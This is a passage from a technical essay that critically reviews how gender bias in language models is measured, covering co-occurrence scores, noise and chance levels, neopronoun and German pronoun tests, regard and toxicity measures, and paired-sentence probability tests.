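One of the six consisted of occupations stereotyped as female, such as *nanny*, *nurse* and *receptionist*. Using it to stand for women in a study of stereotypes would assume the association the study is meant to measure.

In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues rebuilt the experiments from the published description because the original code was not available. They found that the results varied greatly from one list of female words to another.

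Longer lists are not necessarily better. Antoniak and Mimno derived a gender direction from each pair of lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and measured the gap between the average ranks of the female and male words on a scale from 0 to 1. In Wikipedia text, eight pairs of pronouns and family words, such as *sister* and *brother*, scored 0.909. A much longer list from a 2018 paper by Zhao and colleagues scored 0.375. It pairs *sororal* with *fraternal*, *dowry* with *brideprice* and *menopause* with *andropause*. Many of these words are rare, and some have more to do with medicine or marriage customs than with women and men in general. Qian and colleagues' 223 pairs come from an earlier paper led by Zhao, but the two lists may differ.

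These experiments used embeddings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to counts. Some embedding methods also give different results when the same words are paired differently. Counts don't have this problem, because they pool all the female words and all the male words separately. The choice of words still matters, and Antoniak and Mimno recommend repeating a measurement with alternative lists.

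### People whom a two-way list leaves out

Two lists leave out people who are neither women nor men. Adding a third list for counting doesn't solve the problem, because *they* usually refers to several people, and a program that counts neighbouring words can't tell when it refers to one. Neopronouns, newer pronouns such as *xe* and *ze*, are so rare that they would probably be missing from a word-level vocabulary and appear only as the unknown-word token.

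Newer studies use prompts about a single person instead. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) uses 50 templates. Half ask directly for a worker's gender, and half invite a pronoun, as in *I met a nurse the other day*. The study adds up the probabilities of male, female and all other answers, then divides each total by the sum of the three. The third category, "diverse", combines answers such as *non-binary* with *they*, although *they* may only mean that the person's gender is unknown.

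A later revision of the paper covers ten open models from 2023 and 2024. In the five base models, which were not tuned to follow instructions, the diverse share was at most 1.4% for prompts meant to elicit a gender and between 3.5% and 8.4% for prompts meant to elicit a pronoun. It was higher in most of the instruction-tuned versions, reaching 16.2% in one. Because the diverse category is mixed, the increase could reflect caution about guessing as much as any recognition of non-binary people.

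The third category can also change what a two-way comparison seems to show. These are the shares for one model, Gemma-2-9B, when asked directly about jobs that men dominate:

| Version | Male | Female | Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Instruction-tuned | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |

The male share fell by about ten points, which looks like less bias. But the ratio of male to female answers rose from about 100 to 1 to nearly 900 to 1 (a rough figure, because the female share is rounded), so a score based only on that ratio would show far more bias. The share matters if the aim is to avoid assuming that a worker is a man, and the ratio matters if the aim is to treat women and men equally.

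In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested 22 models, the newest from spring 2025, on 11 sets of pronouns: *he*, *she*, singular *they* and eight sets of neopronouns. Their index averages seven scores, which cover areas such as sentiment, occupations and accuracy on mathematics problems. One test gives a model a passage that uses a particular set of pronouns and checks whether the continuation uses the same set. Claude 4 averaged 75% across the sets and GPT-4o 73%, compared with 22% for GPT-2 (2019).

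Models reuse a pronoun they have seen much more easily than they introduce it. When the prompt was a sentence like *My friend is a doctor*, no model produced a neopronoun. The pronoun *they* rarely made up more than 10% of the pronouns for occupations. Some models now use *she* more often than *he*. Claude 4, for example, used *she* 72% of the time and *he* 26%.

The score for occupations compares these shares with an even split between the pronoun sets:

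score = 1 − average over prompts of Σ (share of each set − 1/G)²

G is the number of sets. Shan and colleagues left *they* out of this score because they thought it common enough to skew the results, which seems to conflict with their finding that it is rare. With the ten remaining sets, a model that always used *he* would score 0.10, and one that used *he* and *she* equally often would score 0.60. A perfect score would require using *thon*, one of the neopronouns, as often as *he*. That is a demanding standard, and a low score may be weak evidence of how a model treats women compared with men.

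### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing the gender of a noun that refers to a person usually means changing other words too. *El profesor nuevo* (the new teacher) becomes *la profesora nueva*, with a different article, noun and adjective. Swapping words from a list, as Lu and colleagues did in English, therefore produces ungrammatical sentences in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, as *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod and colleagues, 2019) points out.

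The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the four steps of their alternative. The program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, identifies the other words that must change to agree with it, and puts those words into their new forms. In four languages, this reduced gender stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 without making the sentences less grammatical.

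Counting neighbouring words is also harder in languages with grammatical gender. A table is feminine in Spanish (*la mesa*) and masculine in German (*der Tisch*), so gendered articles and pronouns are often used for things. The German *sie* can mean *she* or *they*, and the capitalised *Sie* can also be the polite *you*. A count based on a simple word list that includes *sie* would treat all of these as references to women.

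*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested whether seven language models use the right German pronoun for a person. It used four forms of each of 60 occupation nouns: masculine (*der Tierarzt*, the vet), feminine (*die Tierärztin*) and two gender-neutral forms (*de Tierarzte* and *dier Tierarzt\*in*). The models chose between *er* (he), *sie* (she) and the neopronouns *en* and *xier*. With no other context, the models almost always matched *er* and *sie* to the noun but almost never chose a neopronoun for the neutral forms. They did considerably better with neopronouns when an earlier sentence contained the right one.

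The models performed worse when sentences about a second person intervened. They were still about equally accurate with *er* (he, 67%) and *sie* (she, 63%), whereas earlier research on English had found a significant gap between *he* and *she*. Mewes and colleagues also ranked occupations by how often a model chose a pronoun that contradicted the noun. The rankings for different grammatical cases showed no significant correlation, although a stable stereotype about hairdressers should appear whether the sentence calls for *er* or *ihm* (him).

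Mewes and colleagues conclude that marking gender more explicitly leads to less stereotyping. The test may also be less able to detect stereotypes when gender is marked. In English, *doctor* can take either *he* or *she*, but *die Ärztin* grammatically requires a feminine pronoun, so a model can show bias only by making a grammatical mistake. Testing whether a model writes *Arzt* or *Ärztin* in the first place would be a closer German equivalent of the English test.

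## Scoring a whole model by the text it generates

A word bias score describes one word, but people who build or use a model usually want to know how biased it is overall. To find out, researchers train the model, sample a large amount of text from it, score every target word in that text, and summarize the scores in one or two numbers. The result depends heavily on how much text they sample.

### Averaging the scores

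Bordia and Bowman scored the million tokens they had sampled from each model, in 2,000 continuations. They then calculated the mean absolute bias (μ) and the standard deviation (σ) of the scores of all N target words:

μ = (1/N) Σ |score(w)|

σ = √{ (1/N) Σ [score(w) − average score]² }

The mean absolute bias ignores the signs because female and male scores would otherwise cancel out. If *nurse* scored 1.39 and *engineer* −1.39, their plain average would be 0. These are the results for the fixed ten-word window, where an untreated model is one that the researchers trained without trying to reduce its bias:

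| Corpus | Training text, μ | Training text, σ | Untreated model, μ | Untreated model, σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

A mean absolute bias of 0.70 means that a typical word is about twice as common near words for one gender as near words for the other, after adjusting for the base rate. The Penn Treebank model looks slightly more biased than the WikiText-2 model here. The order reverses with the unlimited window, where the Penn Treebank model averages 2.23 and the WikiText-2 model 3.48. The Daily Mail model has the lowest figure with both windows.

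The two summaries can differ. If every word scored −0.5, the mean absolute bias would be 0.5 but the standard deviation would be 0, because it measures distance from the average score rather than from neutrality. In the table, however, the two are nearly proportional. The mean absolute bias is always between 75% and 83% of the standard deviation, close to the 80% that a bell curve centred on 0 would give.

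Both summaries also weight every word equally. A word with three co-occurrences counts as much as one with three thousand, and most words in any large vocabulary are rare.

### Raw and normalised ratios

Qian and colleagues used a larger sample, 10,000 documents of 500 words, from a model trained on the Daily Mail. They calculated three figures:

raw bias = (1/N) Σ |ln [c(w,m) / c(w,f)]|

normalised bias = (1/N) Σ |ln {[c(w,m) / c(m)] / [c(w,f) / c(f)]}|

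gender ratio = c(m) / c(f)

Here c(m) and c(f) are the numbers of male and female words in the text, and c(w,m) and c(w,f) are co-occurrence counts, as before. The formulas put the male counts in the numerator, but the absolute values would be the same with the female counts there. The normalised version is in effect Bordia and Bowman's mean absolute bias.

The untreated model had a raw bias of 0.531, a normalised bias of 0.282 and a gender ratio of 1.415. At that ratio, a word unrelated to gender would still appear 1.415 times as often near male words as near female words, giving it a raw score of ln 1.415, or about 0.35. Much of the raw bias may therefore reflect how much more often the model mentions men than women.

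The raw and normalised figures can rank two models differently. In this invented example, each model's text has just two target words:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender ratio | 2 | 1 |
| *doctor*, near female / male words | 50 / 150 | 60 / 100 |
| *nurse*, near female / male words | 90 / 120 | 100 / 60 |
| Raw bias | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Normalised bias | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Model A mentions men twice as often as women, so even *nurse* appears more often near male words, and the model's raw bias is higher than model B's. Halving the male counts to correct for this gives both words a ratio of 1.5 to 1, compared with 1.67 to 1 in model B. Model B therefore treats the two occupations more unequally, although it mentions women and men equally often. Qian and colleagues saw a similar reversal in practice, when a model trained with Bordia and Bowman's bias penalty had a lower raw bias but a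 higher normalised bias than the model trained without it.

Qian and colleagues argue that mentioning one gender more often is itself a form of bias. This is reasonable, but the gender ratio already measures it, so reporting that ratio alongside the normalised bias is clearer than mixing the two in the raw figure.

### How much bias chance produces

Even if no word in a text had any association with gender, the mean absolute bias would be above 0. Some words would appear more often near female words and others near male words by chance, and these differences would not cancel out because the mean uses their absolute values. The chance level is the mean absolute bias that these differences alone would produce.

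Suppose a text has equal numbers of female and male words, and a target word with no association with gender appears about ten times near each. The formula that Valentini and colleagues use for the standard error of a score gives:

SE = √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45

A second sample might well contain twelve female and eight male co-occurrences, for a score of 0.41. Since the average absolute value on a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations, the expected absolute score is 0.80 × 0.45, or about 0.36. A word with n co-occurrences, split about evenly, has a chance level of roughly 1.6/√n:

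| Co-occurrences with gendered words | Standard error | Expected absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Qian and colleagues scored only words with more than 20 co-occurrences, to exclude random effects. But a word just above that cut-off has an expected absolute score of about 0.36 by chance, which is higher than the normalised bias of 0.282 they report for the untreated model. Most of the words they scored presumably had higher counts, so the chance level for the whole list should be lower than 0.36. Noise alone would still produce the full 0.282 if every word had 32 co-occurrences.

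Bordia and Bowman describe no cut-off. The bell curve is a poor approximation for very small counts, but the exact average can be calculated. Among words with five co-occurrences split at random, leaving out those that miss one gender entirely, the expected absolute score is 0.73. With ten co-occurrences it is 0.53. The three untreated models have similar scores of 0.74, 0.70 and 0.51. Counts this small would not be unusual in a million tokens. If 3% of the words in a text are gendered, the twenty positions around a target word contain 0.6 gendered words on average, so a word that occurs ten times has about six co-occurrences. Many words surely have real associations, but the averages alone are not enough to tell how much of the measured bias is real.

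Averaging over more words does not remove this error, because noise raises the expected absolute score of every unbiased word. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that when measurements of a model's accuracy on different groups of people are noisy, their mean absolute deviation overstates, on average, how much accuracy varies between the groups. The same reasoning applies with target words in place of groups.

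The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is easier to correct. Lum and colleagues show that the expected variance of the measurements is the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so a researcher can subtract that error to estimate the true variance. The Daily Mail model's standard deviation of 0.68 corresponds to a variance of 0.46. If the average squared standard error were 0.20, the value for a word that co-occurs ten times with each gender, the true variance would be 0.26 and the true standard deviation 0.51. With five co-occurrences each, the squared standard error would be 0.40 and the true standard deviation 0.25.

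Resampling the data to get a confidence interval adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract a further correction. In their example with income data, uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

### Identical scores in the word tables

The ties among Bordia and Bowman's Daily Mail scores suggested small counts, and their WikiText-2 word tables also contain ties. In text from the untreated WikiText-2 model, *Zenobia*, *cousin*, *readers*, *talent* and *wore* all score 0.88. *Boston*, *Edward*, *Henry*, *idea* and *university* all score −1.06, and *Arts*, *Stephen*, *ambassador* and *youth* all score −1.20.

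The gaps between the scores also match the logarithms of small whole numbers. The gap between −1.06 and 0.88 is 1.94, or about ln 7, and the gap between −1.20 and 0.88 is 2.08, or about ln 8. *Producers* and *stars*, at 1.58, are about ln 2 above 0.88, and *Katherine* and *partners*, at 2.27, are about ln 4 above it.

A simple explanation is that words scoring 0.88 occurred once with each gender. Equal counts give this score if the text contains 2.4 times as many male words as female ones. A score of −1.06 would then mean one female and seven male co-occurrences, and −1.20 one and eight. In the table of twenty male-leaning words, seventeen scores fit a single female co-occurrence and between six and nineteen male ones. The three exceptions are *students*, *wife* and *work*, all common words. Larger counts in the same proportions, such as two and fourteen, are possible, but then ratios such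 as two to fifteen should also appear, and none do among the seventeen.

If this explanation is right, the 95% interval for *university* runs from about −3.2 to 1.0. The list of female-leaning words would also include *readers* and *talent* based on equal counts. Bordia and Bowman selected the words in these tables, so other words may have had more co-occurrences.

### Separating bias from noise

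Comparing two texts fairly requires samples of the same size. Four times as much text gives each word about four times as many co-occurrences and halves the score expected by chance, so a model can look less biased only because a researcher sampled more text from it. A longer text also adds new rare words, which raise the average score again unless the researcher fixes the list of target words beforehand. Even texts of equal length can have different chance levels if one contains far fewer gendered words.

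Shuffling the gender labels measures the chance level directly. The program randomly reassigns the labels *female* and *male* among the individual gendered words, keeping the total for each gender the same, and recalculates the mean absolute bias. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The average of the results is the chance level, and the real figure should be higher than nearly all of them. Because co-occurrences cluster, swapping the labels of whole documents gives a more realistic estimate than treating each gendered word separately.

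*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used a similar check. It randomly split the texts a model wrote about women into two halves and calculated co-occurrence scores between them, then did the same for men. If the scores between women and men are distributed very differently from the scores within one gender, the model's word choice depends on gender. The study compares whole distributions because two sets of scores can have the same average but different extremes. Each half contains only half as many texts, so unless the samples for the main comparison are equally small, the within-gender scores are about 1.4 times as noisy, which makes real bias harder to detect.

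None of these checks covers differences between training runs. A model's final parameters depend partly on random choices at the start of training, so two models trained in the same way on the same text can have different scores. Sampling more text from one model improves the estimate for that model only. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs and found that accuracy was mostly consistent among models of the same size, while gender bias measures varied widely. The paper attributes this more to unreliable measures, such as small benchmarks with poor test items, than to real differences in bias. Showing that one training method produces less biased models than another therefore requires several runs of each.

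### Scoring what the text says about each gender

Co-occurrence scores show which words appear near *she* and *he*, but not whether the text is complimentary. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) tested this by giving models the start of a sentence, such as *The woman worked as* or *The man was known for*, and scoring the completions. It introduced a measure called regard, which is whether a sentence would make readers think well or badly of the person described. Regard differs from sentiment, which is the overall tone of the language. In the paper's example of a person who "was a pimp and her friend was happy", the sentiment is positive but the regard is negative.

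Five of their sentence openings concerned occupations and five concerned respect. The researchers collected 500 completions for each combination of topic and group from two models, one of them a small version of GPT-2. GPT-2 produced more negative completions about men for the respect openings but more about women for the occupation openings, partly because the word *prostitute* came up often in the latter. Averaging over both topics could make the model look unbiased.

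To score so many completions, Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on sentences that people had labelled. The classifier was right almost 80% of the time, but the test set had only 30 sentences, so its true accuracy could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower. Regard also can only be scored on sentences that make sense, which Bordia and Bowman's models seldom produced.

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) collected 23,679 openings from Wikipedia for *BOLD*, each six to nine words long, because they wanted more natural openings than hand-written templates. The 3,204 openings in the gender set are all about actors and actresses, so that differences between women's and men's professions do not affect the comparison. Before scoring a completed text, they replaced the person's name with *Person*, in case the scoring tool was biased.

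The results depend on the measure. Across all the texts, including the Wikipedia originals, 6.9% of those about men and 4.7% of those about women had negative sentiment, which suggests a bias against men. But among GPT-2's texts, 33.0% of those about women and 27.9% of those about men had negative regard, and 18.6% and 21.8%, respectively, had positive regard.

BOLD also tests the opposite direction, starting from a profession and counting gendered words in the completion. For openings about science and technology, GPT-2 produced 127 texts with mostly male words and 17 with mostly female words. For healthcare it produced 31 and 52. The standard error formula gives a 95% interval for the male-to-female ratio of about 4.5 to 12 in science and technology and 0.4 to 0.9 in healthcare. Both intervals exclude 1, which would mean equal numbers, but over 90% of the texts for these professions had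 no clear majority of either gender's words and did not count toward the ratio.

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) used BOLD's gender openings to test how much the result depends on the setup. They divided the average toxicity (offensiveness) of completions about women by the average for men. With GPT-2, this ratio rose from 1.07 for ten-token completions to 1.43 for fifty-token ones. Changing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed which gender had the more toxic ten-token completions. With GPT-3, a later and much larger model, the ratio was 1.83 using one toxicity classifier and 0.85 using another, with the same settings.

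The classifiers flagged some completions that did not insult the person described, including one in which a bride was the victim of a crime. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several sets of openings, measures and sampling settings, and having people check some of the completions. Co-occurrence counts do not need a classifier, which removes one source of disagreement, but they still depend on the sampling temperature.

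### More women, described differently

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, studied who appears in generated text separately from how the text describes them. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b to write personas and biographies for 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. A program then sorted the texts by their pronouns and by titles such as *Ms.* and *Mr.*

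On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, even in occupations that men dominate. For most occupations, the share of women was higher than in United States employment statistics. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 favoured women more than the older GPT-3.5 did. Non-binary people were almost absent. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 wrote about none in any occupation, and GPT-4o-mini wrote about none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

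To compare the descriptions, the researchers sampled until they had at least 100 texts about each gender for every occupation and prompt. This took about 1,000 texts on average, because some occupations produced so few texts about men. They left out occupations where either gender made up less than 10% of the texts. For the rest, they identified the words that distinguished texts about women from texts about men, and removed the pronouns.

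They then checked whether these differences resembled the ones that appear when a prompt does specify a gender. Let S be the words that distinguish one gender when the prompt leaves gender open, and let F and M be the words that distinguish women and men when the prompt names it. An embedding represents each word, and the program finds the distance from each word in S to the nearest word in F, averages these distances, and does the same for M:

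score(S) = average distance to F − average distance to M

A negative score means the words are closer to those used for explicitly female characters. In every occupation and model tested, texts about women scored lower than texts about men. The gap was wider on average for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o-mini also wrote about women more often.

Words related to *empathy*, *passion*, *inspire* and *advocate* were more typical of women, while *sports* and *basketball* were more typical of men. Many of the words typical of women are flattering, so a sentiment score might not show the difference, or might show it as favouring women. Mickel and colleagues argue that such praise can still do harm, for instance by implying that women are responsible for promoting diversity.

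They also sorted the distinguishing words into 1,500 clusters and reported that 89.7% of the clusters were at least 50% more prevalent for one gender. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the clusters contained only words already selected by a test for differences between genders. The comparison with explicitly gendered prompts is more convincing because it uses a separate set of texts.

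The results show that a gender ratio cannot replace a measure of association, because a model can raise the share of women well above half while describing them in more stereotyped terms. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact shares may not apply to current models.

### Combining many continuations

Any method that relies on sampled text may miss rare continuations. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using samples to find interesting words and then reading their probabilities from the model.

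The TreeTracer tool inserts a set of female names and a set of male names into the same sentence. In the case studies, it used 15 names per group and sampled 15 continuations per name, or 225 per group, at a temperature of 0.8. It combines the continuations into a branching diagram, in which sentences share a path until their words differ. It draws only the most common sentence structures to keep the diagram readable.

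For each word in the combined diagram, the tool also calculates the word's average probability after the female names, P(F), and after the male names, P(M), even if the word appeared in only one group's samples. It reports the female share:

R = P(F) / [P(F) + P(M)]

An R of 0.5 means that the word is equally likely after both sets of names. The value ln [R / (1 − R)] is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which puts the result on the same scale as a word bias score. Pelossi and colleagues tested Apertus-8B-Base, an open model, with the sentence *After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a*:

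| Next word | Female share, R | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| teacher | 60.2% | 0.41 |
| lawyer | 48.7% | −0.05 |
| doctor | 40.7% | −0.38 |
| professional | 31.4% | −0.78 |

These figures come directly from the model's probabilities, so they have no sampling noise from the continuations. They still depend on which names and sentence the researchers chose, and on which continuations the sample contained. The figure for *professional* comes from only five continuations, which went on to phrases such as *soccer player*, so its low female share may reflect sport more than professional work in general.

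## Comparing next-word probabilities in paired sentences

In sampled text, most words appear near gendered words too rarely for a reliable bias score. The paired-sentence test avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a word, such as *doctor*, after two openings that differ only in a gendered word.

### Lu and colleagues' test

Lu and colleagues started from a general definition of bias. For a set D of matched pairs (a, b) and a scoring function s, the bias is the average difference in score:

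bias(D) = average over the pairs in D of [s(a) − s(b)]

For a language model, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the next word. The opening with the male word comes first in each pair, so a positive result indicates male bias. The word bias score uses the opposite sign convention.

They used four openings: *He is a*, *he is a*, *The man is a* and *the man is a*. A program made the female versions by swapping in *She* or *woman*. Apart from the capital letters, the list contains only two different sentences. Lu and colleagues illustrate the test with these log probabilities:

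| Next word | After *He is a* | After *She is a* | Difference | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | −9.72 | −9.77 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| nurse | −8.99 | −8.97 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

Taking exponentials gives *doctor* a probability of about 1 in 16,600 after *He is a* and 1 in 17,500 after *She is a*, so it is 5% more likely after *He is a*. *Nurse* is 2% more likely after *She is a*. Both differences are much smaller than the one between the occupations, since *nurse* is about twice as likely as *doctor* after either pronoun.

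To score the whole model, Lu and colleagues averaged each occupation's differences over the four openings, took the absolute value, and averaged over the occupations. Their WikiText-2 model had a very small bias. It scored 0.054, which means a typical occupation was about 5.5% more likely after the words for one gender than after those for the other. In text from Bordia and Bowman's WikiText-2 model, the mean absolute bias was 0.70, or a ratio of two to one.

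Counting noise inflates the 0.70, and the order of averaging lowers the 0.054 because scores with opposite signs cancel. If an occupation scored 0.10 with two of the openings and −0.06 with the other two, its average would be 0.02, even though the scores had an average size of 0.08. Gendered words and occupations are also both fairly sparse in the training text, so the model had little to learn from. Its perplexity was 83.39, worse than the 65.8 of Merity and colleagues' model on the same corpus. The score may therefore be low because the model had learned few associations of any kind, which makes it weak evidence that the text was balanced.

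### Occupation given gender, and gender given occupation

Qian and colleagues ran the test in two directions. One measures how a gendered word changes the probability of an occupation, as when *doctor* follows *She is a*. The other measures how an occupation changes the probability of a gendered word, as when *woman* follows *The doctor is a*:

occupation given gender = average of |ln [p(occupation | female word) / p(occupation | male word)]|

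gender given occupation = average of |ln [p(female word | occupation) / p(male word | occupation)]|

Each average covers every combination of an occupation and one of the 223 gendered pairs.

The second measure depends on how common the gendered words are in general. In this invented example, the model favours *he* even when the opening names no occupation:

| Opening | P(she) | P(he) | ln [P(she) / P(he)] | After subtracting the neutral score |
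|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person said that | 0.06 | 0.15 | −0.92 | – |
| The doctor said that | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.92 | 0 |
| The engineer said that | 0.04 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.69 |
| The nurse said that | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the score of the neutral opening, which uses *person*, isolates what the occupation adds. The female-to-male ratio for *doctor* is the same as for *person*, so the occupation adds nothing, while *nurse* multiplies the ratio by two and a half. Without this correction, *doctor* looks strongly male and *nurse* looks neutral.

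Bayes' rule explains why this works. For frequencies within a single text:

p(she | doctor) / p(he | doctor) = [p(doctor | she) / p(doctor | he)] × [p(she) / p(he)]

The last factor is the base rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the base rate adds the same amount to every occupation's score and can be removed with one subtraction. A model's probabilities follow the rule only loosely, because *She is a doctor* and *The doctor is a woman* are different sentences. Lu and colleagues put the pronoun in the opening so that its own probability would not affect the score.

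*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) sets out a version of the correction, first proposed by Kurita and colleagues in 2019, for masked language models such as BERT. These models fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. The formula compares the probability of *he* when the occupation is visible with its probability when the occupation is hidden too:

association(he, programmer) = ln { p(he | ___ is a programmer) / p(he | ___ is a ___) }

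Subtracting this figure from the corresponding figure for *she* gives a corrected score like those in the table. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that researchers proposed such corrections after finding *he* more probable than *she* with most occupations.

Correcting for a neutral baseline can change the direction of a result. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, gave GPT-2 XL the sentence *The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by*, followed by *him* or *her*. The female share was 53% with *The chef* and 65% with *Someone* in its place. *Chef* seems to lean slightly female on the first figure alone, but relative to the neutral version it multiplies the odds of *him* by about 1.6.

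Whether to subtract the neutral word's score depends on what the researcher wants to know. A model's tendency to write *he* for an unspecified person is itself a bias, and the corrected score hides it. Subtraction also requires a word that is actually neutral, which is hard to guarantee even for *person*.

### A reported average that is too large

Qian and colleagues' untreated Daily Mail model scored 1.447 for gender given occupation and 97.762 for occupation given gender. The first figure is a plausible average, equivalent to a ratio of about 4.3 to 1, but the second is implausible. An average log ratio of 97.762 would make an occupation about 3 × 10⁴² times as likely after one gendered word as after its partner. Because no probability can exceed 1, the smaller probability would have to be less than 1 in 10⁴². If the training text contained that less likely pairing even once, the loss on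 the occupation word would be about 98 or more, while this model's average loss was about 4.8.

Perhaps the program added up the values for the 223 pairs without dividing by 223. The average would then be 97.762 / 223, or 0.44, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.55 to 1. Nothing in the paper confirms this, and adding up the values for the occupations without dividing by the number of occupations would also inflate the figure. Neither omission would affect the percentage changes that Qian and colleagues report between models, because a constant factor cancels out.

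Even 0.44 would be about eight times Lu and colleagues' 0.054. The two studies used different training texts and calculated their figures differently. Qian and colleagues took the absolute value for each pair before averaging, so opposite results for *he* and *man* could not cancel out.

Much of the 1.447 probably comes from base rates within pairs. The overall surplus of male words in this model's text would add only 0.35 to a log ratio, but single pairs can be much more lopsided. If the model gave *congressman* twenty times the probability of *congresswoman* in every context, that pair would contribute ln 20, or 3.0, for every occupation on the list, even though no occupation changed the ratio.

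*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) tested BERT models both by hiding the occupation and by hiding the gendered word, and preferred hiding the occupation. It reports average probabilities of about 0.75 to 0.85 for traditionally male occupations such as *engineer*, *programmer* and *scientist* in sentences containing male terms. Three words can't all have a probability that high in the same blank, so these figures must either come from different sentences or be shares of something narrower than the whole vocabulary.

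### Does gender cause the difference?

Lu and colleagues say that their definition loosely follows causal testing, in which a researcher changes one thing and attributes any change in the result to it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The two openings differ only in gender.
2. The model gives the next word different probabilities after them.
3. Therefore, gender caused the difference.

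A trained model produces the same next-word probabilities each time it receives the same opening, so when two openings differ by only one word, any difference in the probabilities comes from that word. This is stronger evidence than a co-occurrence count, because *nurse* and *she* may appear together for another reason, such as a story's subject.

The first premise is harder to defend, because *he* and *she* differ in more than gender. *He* is more frequent in most corpora, so the model was trained on more examples of what follows it. The two pronouns may also introduce different kinds of sentence. Suppose a model gives 12% of its probability to occupations after *He is a* and 10% after *She is a*, perhaps because its training text contains more career biographies of men. If each occupation's share of that probability were the same after both pronouns, every occupation would still score ln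 1.2, or 0.18, towards male. These scores would correctly reflect one kind of bias, since the model is more likely to give an occupation after *He is a*, but the model would have no stereotype about which jobs men do.

A signed average would show such a general lean. Lu and colleagues calculated one for a coreference system, a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. The signed average was 2.74, compared with 2.95 when the signs were ignored, so almost all of that system's bias was towards men. They don't report a signed average for the language model.

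Other pairs differ in style as well as gender. Lu and colleagues' list matches *millionaire* with *millionairess* and *proprietor* with *proprietress*. Their language-model test didn't use these pairs, but a test that averages over a long list will include some like them. If *programmer* were less likely after *The millionairess is a*, the reason might be that *millionairess* belongs to an older kind of prose than *programmer* does. A useful check is to swap two words for the same gender, such as *man* and *gentleman*. If that changes the probability of *programmer* as much as swapping *man* and *woman* does, the difference between *man* and *woman* is weak evidence of gender bias.

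The conclusion also applies only to the tested sentences, which may not be typical of the text the model processes and generates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) point out in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* that templates are usually very short, express a single idea, and lack the variety of natural text.

### How the wording changes the result

Seshadri and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewording templates from earlier studies while keeping roughly the same meaning. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the changes. One test used RoBERTa, a masked model, and the template *[person] is [trait]*. For each trait, a score corrected for the base rate showed whether the model associated it more with men or with women:

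| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.09% | 2.74% |

The model associated most traits with women when the sentences used *is*, but most of them with men when the sentences used *was*. The percentages somewhat exaggerate this instability because they count only the sign of each score. If most scores are close to 0, a small shift can change the sign of many of them. Still, a researcher who had tried only one wording would not have known that the result depended on it.

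The same happened when the researchers used a significance test. They made 40 rewordings of seven templates for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative. Thirteen rewordings gave a different result from the original template. A significant bias towards men disappeared in nine and reversed in one, and three showed a bias that the original had not.

The template also mattered more than the gendered words in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025). With BERT-large, one family of templates detected a gender bias for all four character traits compared, including *empathy* and *order*, while another detected none. The score for *empathy* was 2.49 with the first family and 0.07 with the second. Cutting the list of gendered pairs from 94 to 7 made only a slight difference.

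Text before the test sentence can also affect the probabilities. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) asked models to choose *he* or *she* for a worker such as a mechanic. In some versions, an earlier sentence mentioned the mechanic and a customer, and used a pronoun that revealed the customer's gender. The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's, yet the added sentence made the probabilities of the mechanic's pronoun unstable in every model tested. A score from an isolated sentence may therefore be a poor predictor of the score for the same sentence in a longer passage.

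### The test in larger models

The paired-sentence test outlasted word-level models. OpenAI used the direction from occupation to gender when it introduced GPT-3 in 2020. For 388 occupations, its researchers gave the model openings such as *The detective was a* and compared the probabilities of male words, such as *man*, with those of female words, such as *woman*. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. They also added an adjective:

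| Opening | Average ln [P(female) / P(male)] | Male-to-female ratio |
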